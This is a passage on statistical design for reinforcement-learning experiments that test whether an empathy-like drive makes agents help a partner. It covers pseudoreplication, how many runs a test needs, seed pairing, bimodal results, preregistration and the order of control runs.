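Suppose the helping rate of 0.70 is an average over ten training runs, each tested for 100 episodes. All the episodes from one run come from the same learned policy, so the 1,000 episodes provide only ten independent observations of the drive's effect. If the helping rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average is about 0.08, and testing each run for more episodes would barely reduce it. Treating all 1,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.014, less than a fifth of the correct value.

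Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes an experiment with one treated rat, one untreated rat and 100 brain cells from each. Analyzing the cells as 200 independent measurements is wrong because any effect of the treatment can't be separated from the natural difference between the two rats. The mistake is common. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed studies that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Only 22% replicated the right unit, and 46% had pseudoreplication.

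The 120 reputation-seeking agents learned as one population, so they count as one run. The same rule applies to animals that share a cage. If all four mice in one cage get one drug and all four in another get a different drug, the sample size is two, not eight, as Reynolds (2026) explains in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) also counted runs rather than agents. It compared four population sizes, with five runs of each, and its statistical test for the game HarvestPatch has 16 degrees of freedom, which is the 20 runs minus the four averages, one for each size.

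Pairing agents from different runs creates another kind of dependence. Eight runs can form 28 pairs, but a single bad policy affects seven of them. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well separately trained agents coordinate, therefore uses each run in only one pair when calculating standard errors. Eight runs of one program then give four independent pairs. The plan here avoids both kinds of dependence by using a scripted partner, so each run has only one learner.

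Reinforcement learning researchers have known for years that results from a few runs can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups differed "significantly" (p = 0.0016). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and then drew small samples from these runs. Scores from a few runs varied so much that some published rankings were probably wrong. They recommended reporting intervals instead of single scores or significance tests. Their advice shaped later guidance for multi-agent learning, including Gorsane and colleagues' recommendation to use ten training runs by default and the same tuning budget for every baseline.

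Some current multi-agent work still trains only one policy per method. *TANDEM* (2026) compares such policies over 100 test episodes, each in a world the policy hasn't seen, and limits its conclusions to those policies. This is a legitimate way to compare policies with limited resources, but it can't show what a drive usually does.

### How many runs the test needs

The standard formula for comparing two conditions is

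n = 2(z_α + z_β)² σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of runs in each condition, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84, so n is about 15.7σ²/Δ². *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to apply this kind of calculation to reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.05 between its runs. With that value, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per condition, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99.

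An interaction compares four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance of the estimate and therefore the number of runs needed per condition. The table assumes σ is 0.25.

| Effect to detect | Ablation, runs per condition | Interaction, runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.10 | 99 | 197 |

Testing the interaction also requires four conditions instead of two, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many runs in total. Interactions are often smaller than the main effect. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes an interaction half as large, which multiplies the number of runs by four again, to 16 times as many.

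The interaction in outcome B is 0.48, so the formula gives 9 runs per condition. This number is low because the object removes almost all of the drive's effect. If the object removed only 70% of the effect, the interaction would be 0.35 and the test would need 17 runs per condition, about four times as many as the ablation needs. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the same ratio for psychology experiments.

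The smallest run counts in the table are too low because the formula treats σ as known. An experimenter has to estimate σ from trial runs, and a few runs can have similar scores by chance. *CRAX* (2026) trained safety-focused agents with 20 seeds per task. The half-width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% of the mean score at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first runs happened to be similar. Ten runs per condition is a safer minimum here.

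With ten runs, the 95% interval for the interaction extends about 0.32 either side of the estimate. In outcome B it runs from 0.16 to 0.80, which supports the claim that the helping is directed at the partner. In outcome A it runs from −0.29 to 0.35. That interval doesn't refute the claim, because the partner could still account for more than half of the drive's effect. Even if the estimate were again 0.03, ruling out a partner-dependent part of 0.25 or more would take about 21 runs per condition, and ruling out 0.10 or more would take nearly 200.

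A significant effect of the drive with the partner but not with the object doesn't establish an interaction. Inferring one from this pattern is a common mistake, which Data Colada lists among the reasons why so many interaction studies seem to work. Suppose the effect is 0.30 with the partner and 0.20 with the object, each ±0.25. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the difference between the effects is 0.10 ± 0.35, which is no evidence that the drive's effect depends on the partner.

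### Using the same seeds in every condition

An experimenter can get by with fewer runs by using the same seeds in all four conditions. Runs with the same seed start from the same network and have the same random events, so subtracting one run's helping rate from another's cancels some of the random variation. Each seed gives four helping rates, which combine into one estimate of the interaction, and the interval comes from the spread of these estimates across seeds.

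Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing government policies with and without a basic income over 22 shared seeds. Under one objective, basic income reduced an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018 with the same runs treated as independent.

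If the correlation between runs with the same seed is ρ, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by about 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a test that needed 32 runs per condition needs about 16. The correlations in Sharma's economy were between 0.68 and 0.99, but a drive could change learning so much that two runs with the same seed end up unrelated. Pairing then doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, and if the correlation is negative, it makes the estimate less precise. Trial runs can show whether pairing helps.

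### When some runs help and others never do

A helping rate of 0.70 can mean that every agent helps in 70% of episodes, or that seven agents out of ten always help and three never do. In the second case, the drive makes agents more likely to learn to help, and each agent's behavior hardly varies after learning.

Such splits are common. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, which the usual mean and standard deviation did not reveal.

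If the agent in each run of outcome B either always helped or never did, the standard deviations would be between 0.40 and 0.46, and detecting the interaction would take 24 runs per condition instead of 9. The experimenter should show each run separately and report the share of runs in which the agent learned to help. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for shares, which work even when every run succeeds. Its interval for 50 successes in 50 runs is 92.9% to 100%. For 7 successes in 10 runs, the Wilson interval is 40% to 89%.

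Agarwal and colleagues' advice to average only the middle half of the runs doesn't suit this test, because it can discard the agents that never help, and those agents are part of the answer. They recommend it for summarizing many tasks, because a few extreme scores can distort an ordinary mean. But if six of eight agents always help and two never do, the middle half gives a helping rate of 1.0, while the average of all eight is 0.75.

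### What to fix in advance

The most useful thing to write down before the main runs is what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Drive on, live partner | Drive off, live partner | Drive on, object | Replayed reward, live partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief at the partner's distress | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Relief at melting frost | High | Low | High | Low |
| Any added reward | High | Low | High or low | High |
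| Pressing the lever pays for itself | High | High | High | High |

All four explanations predict the same result when the drive is on and the partner is live, so helping in that condition doesn't distinguish between them. For "any added reward", the prediction with the object depends on whether the object triggers the drive. The experimenter should define high and low helping rates, because otherwise a rate of 0.40 could fit almost any row.

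The plan also has to fix the main outcome, the smallest effect that matters, the number of runs, the test worlds and the rules for tuning. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that searching over enough settings is almost certain to produce false positives. If researchers can't name the settings beforehand, they can register the method for choosing them. They should also keep exploratory runs separate from the runs that test the hypothesis, here by tuning agents with and without the drive on one set of seeds and reporting results from another.

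Two choices are especially tempting to make after the runs: when to measure helping and what to do with failed runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting an algorithm's best score instead of its final score could change results by more than the difference between algorithms. The experimenter should therefore measure the final policy here, since picking the moment when each agent helped most would inflate the helping rate. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) includes every seed in its results, even one that collapsed. This test needs a similar rule because the drive itself might make failures more or less likely.

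Registration is still unusual in machine learning, but there is some evidence that it helps. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) had researchers use a registration template for a practice prediction task and then interviewed them. Without the protocol, several might have overstated how well their models predicted new data. Researchers who register a study can still explore the results, as long as they label what they find as exploratory and test it on new runs.

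### Which controls to run first

The experimenter can run some checks before training any helpers. One is to calculate from the payoffs whether the drive should change the best action. Another is to show the distress network a picture of a block behind frosted glass. If the network's distress estimate falls when the frost melts, outcome A is likely, and the experimenter can fix the network first.

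The first 20 runs should compare ten agents with the drive and ten matched baselines, all with a partner that never repays, so that repayment can't hide the drive's effect. If the drive makes little difference even here, the experimenter should check whether agents can learn to press the lever at all, for instance by giving them a flat bonus, before running more controls.

The next ten runs should keep the drive on and replace the partner with the object, because the two outcomes differ most in this condition (0.65 or 0.22). Another ten with the object and the drive off would complete the four conditions. The 40 runs in total are enough to detect the interaction in outcome B if σ is about 0.25. Ten more with replayed rewards would test whether any added reward is enough to produce the behavior.

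An ordinary significance test gives too many false positives if the experimenter keeps adding runs and checking until the result is significant. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, 2023) describes a test designed for this situation. The experimenter adds runs in batches and stops once the test detects a difference between the algorithms, and the overall chance of a false positive stays low. The experimenter would need to choose this method before looking at any results.

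Tests in other worlds should come last, since there is no reason to generalize an effect that may depend on frost. To save runs, the experimenter can draw a new world for each seed, varying the food supply and the loss from pressing the lever, and train one agent with the drive and one without it in each world. Forty runs then cover 20 worlds and can show whether the drive increases helping on average over the chosen range. Finding out which settings matter would take a larger experiment.
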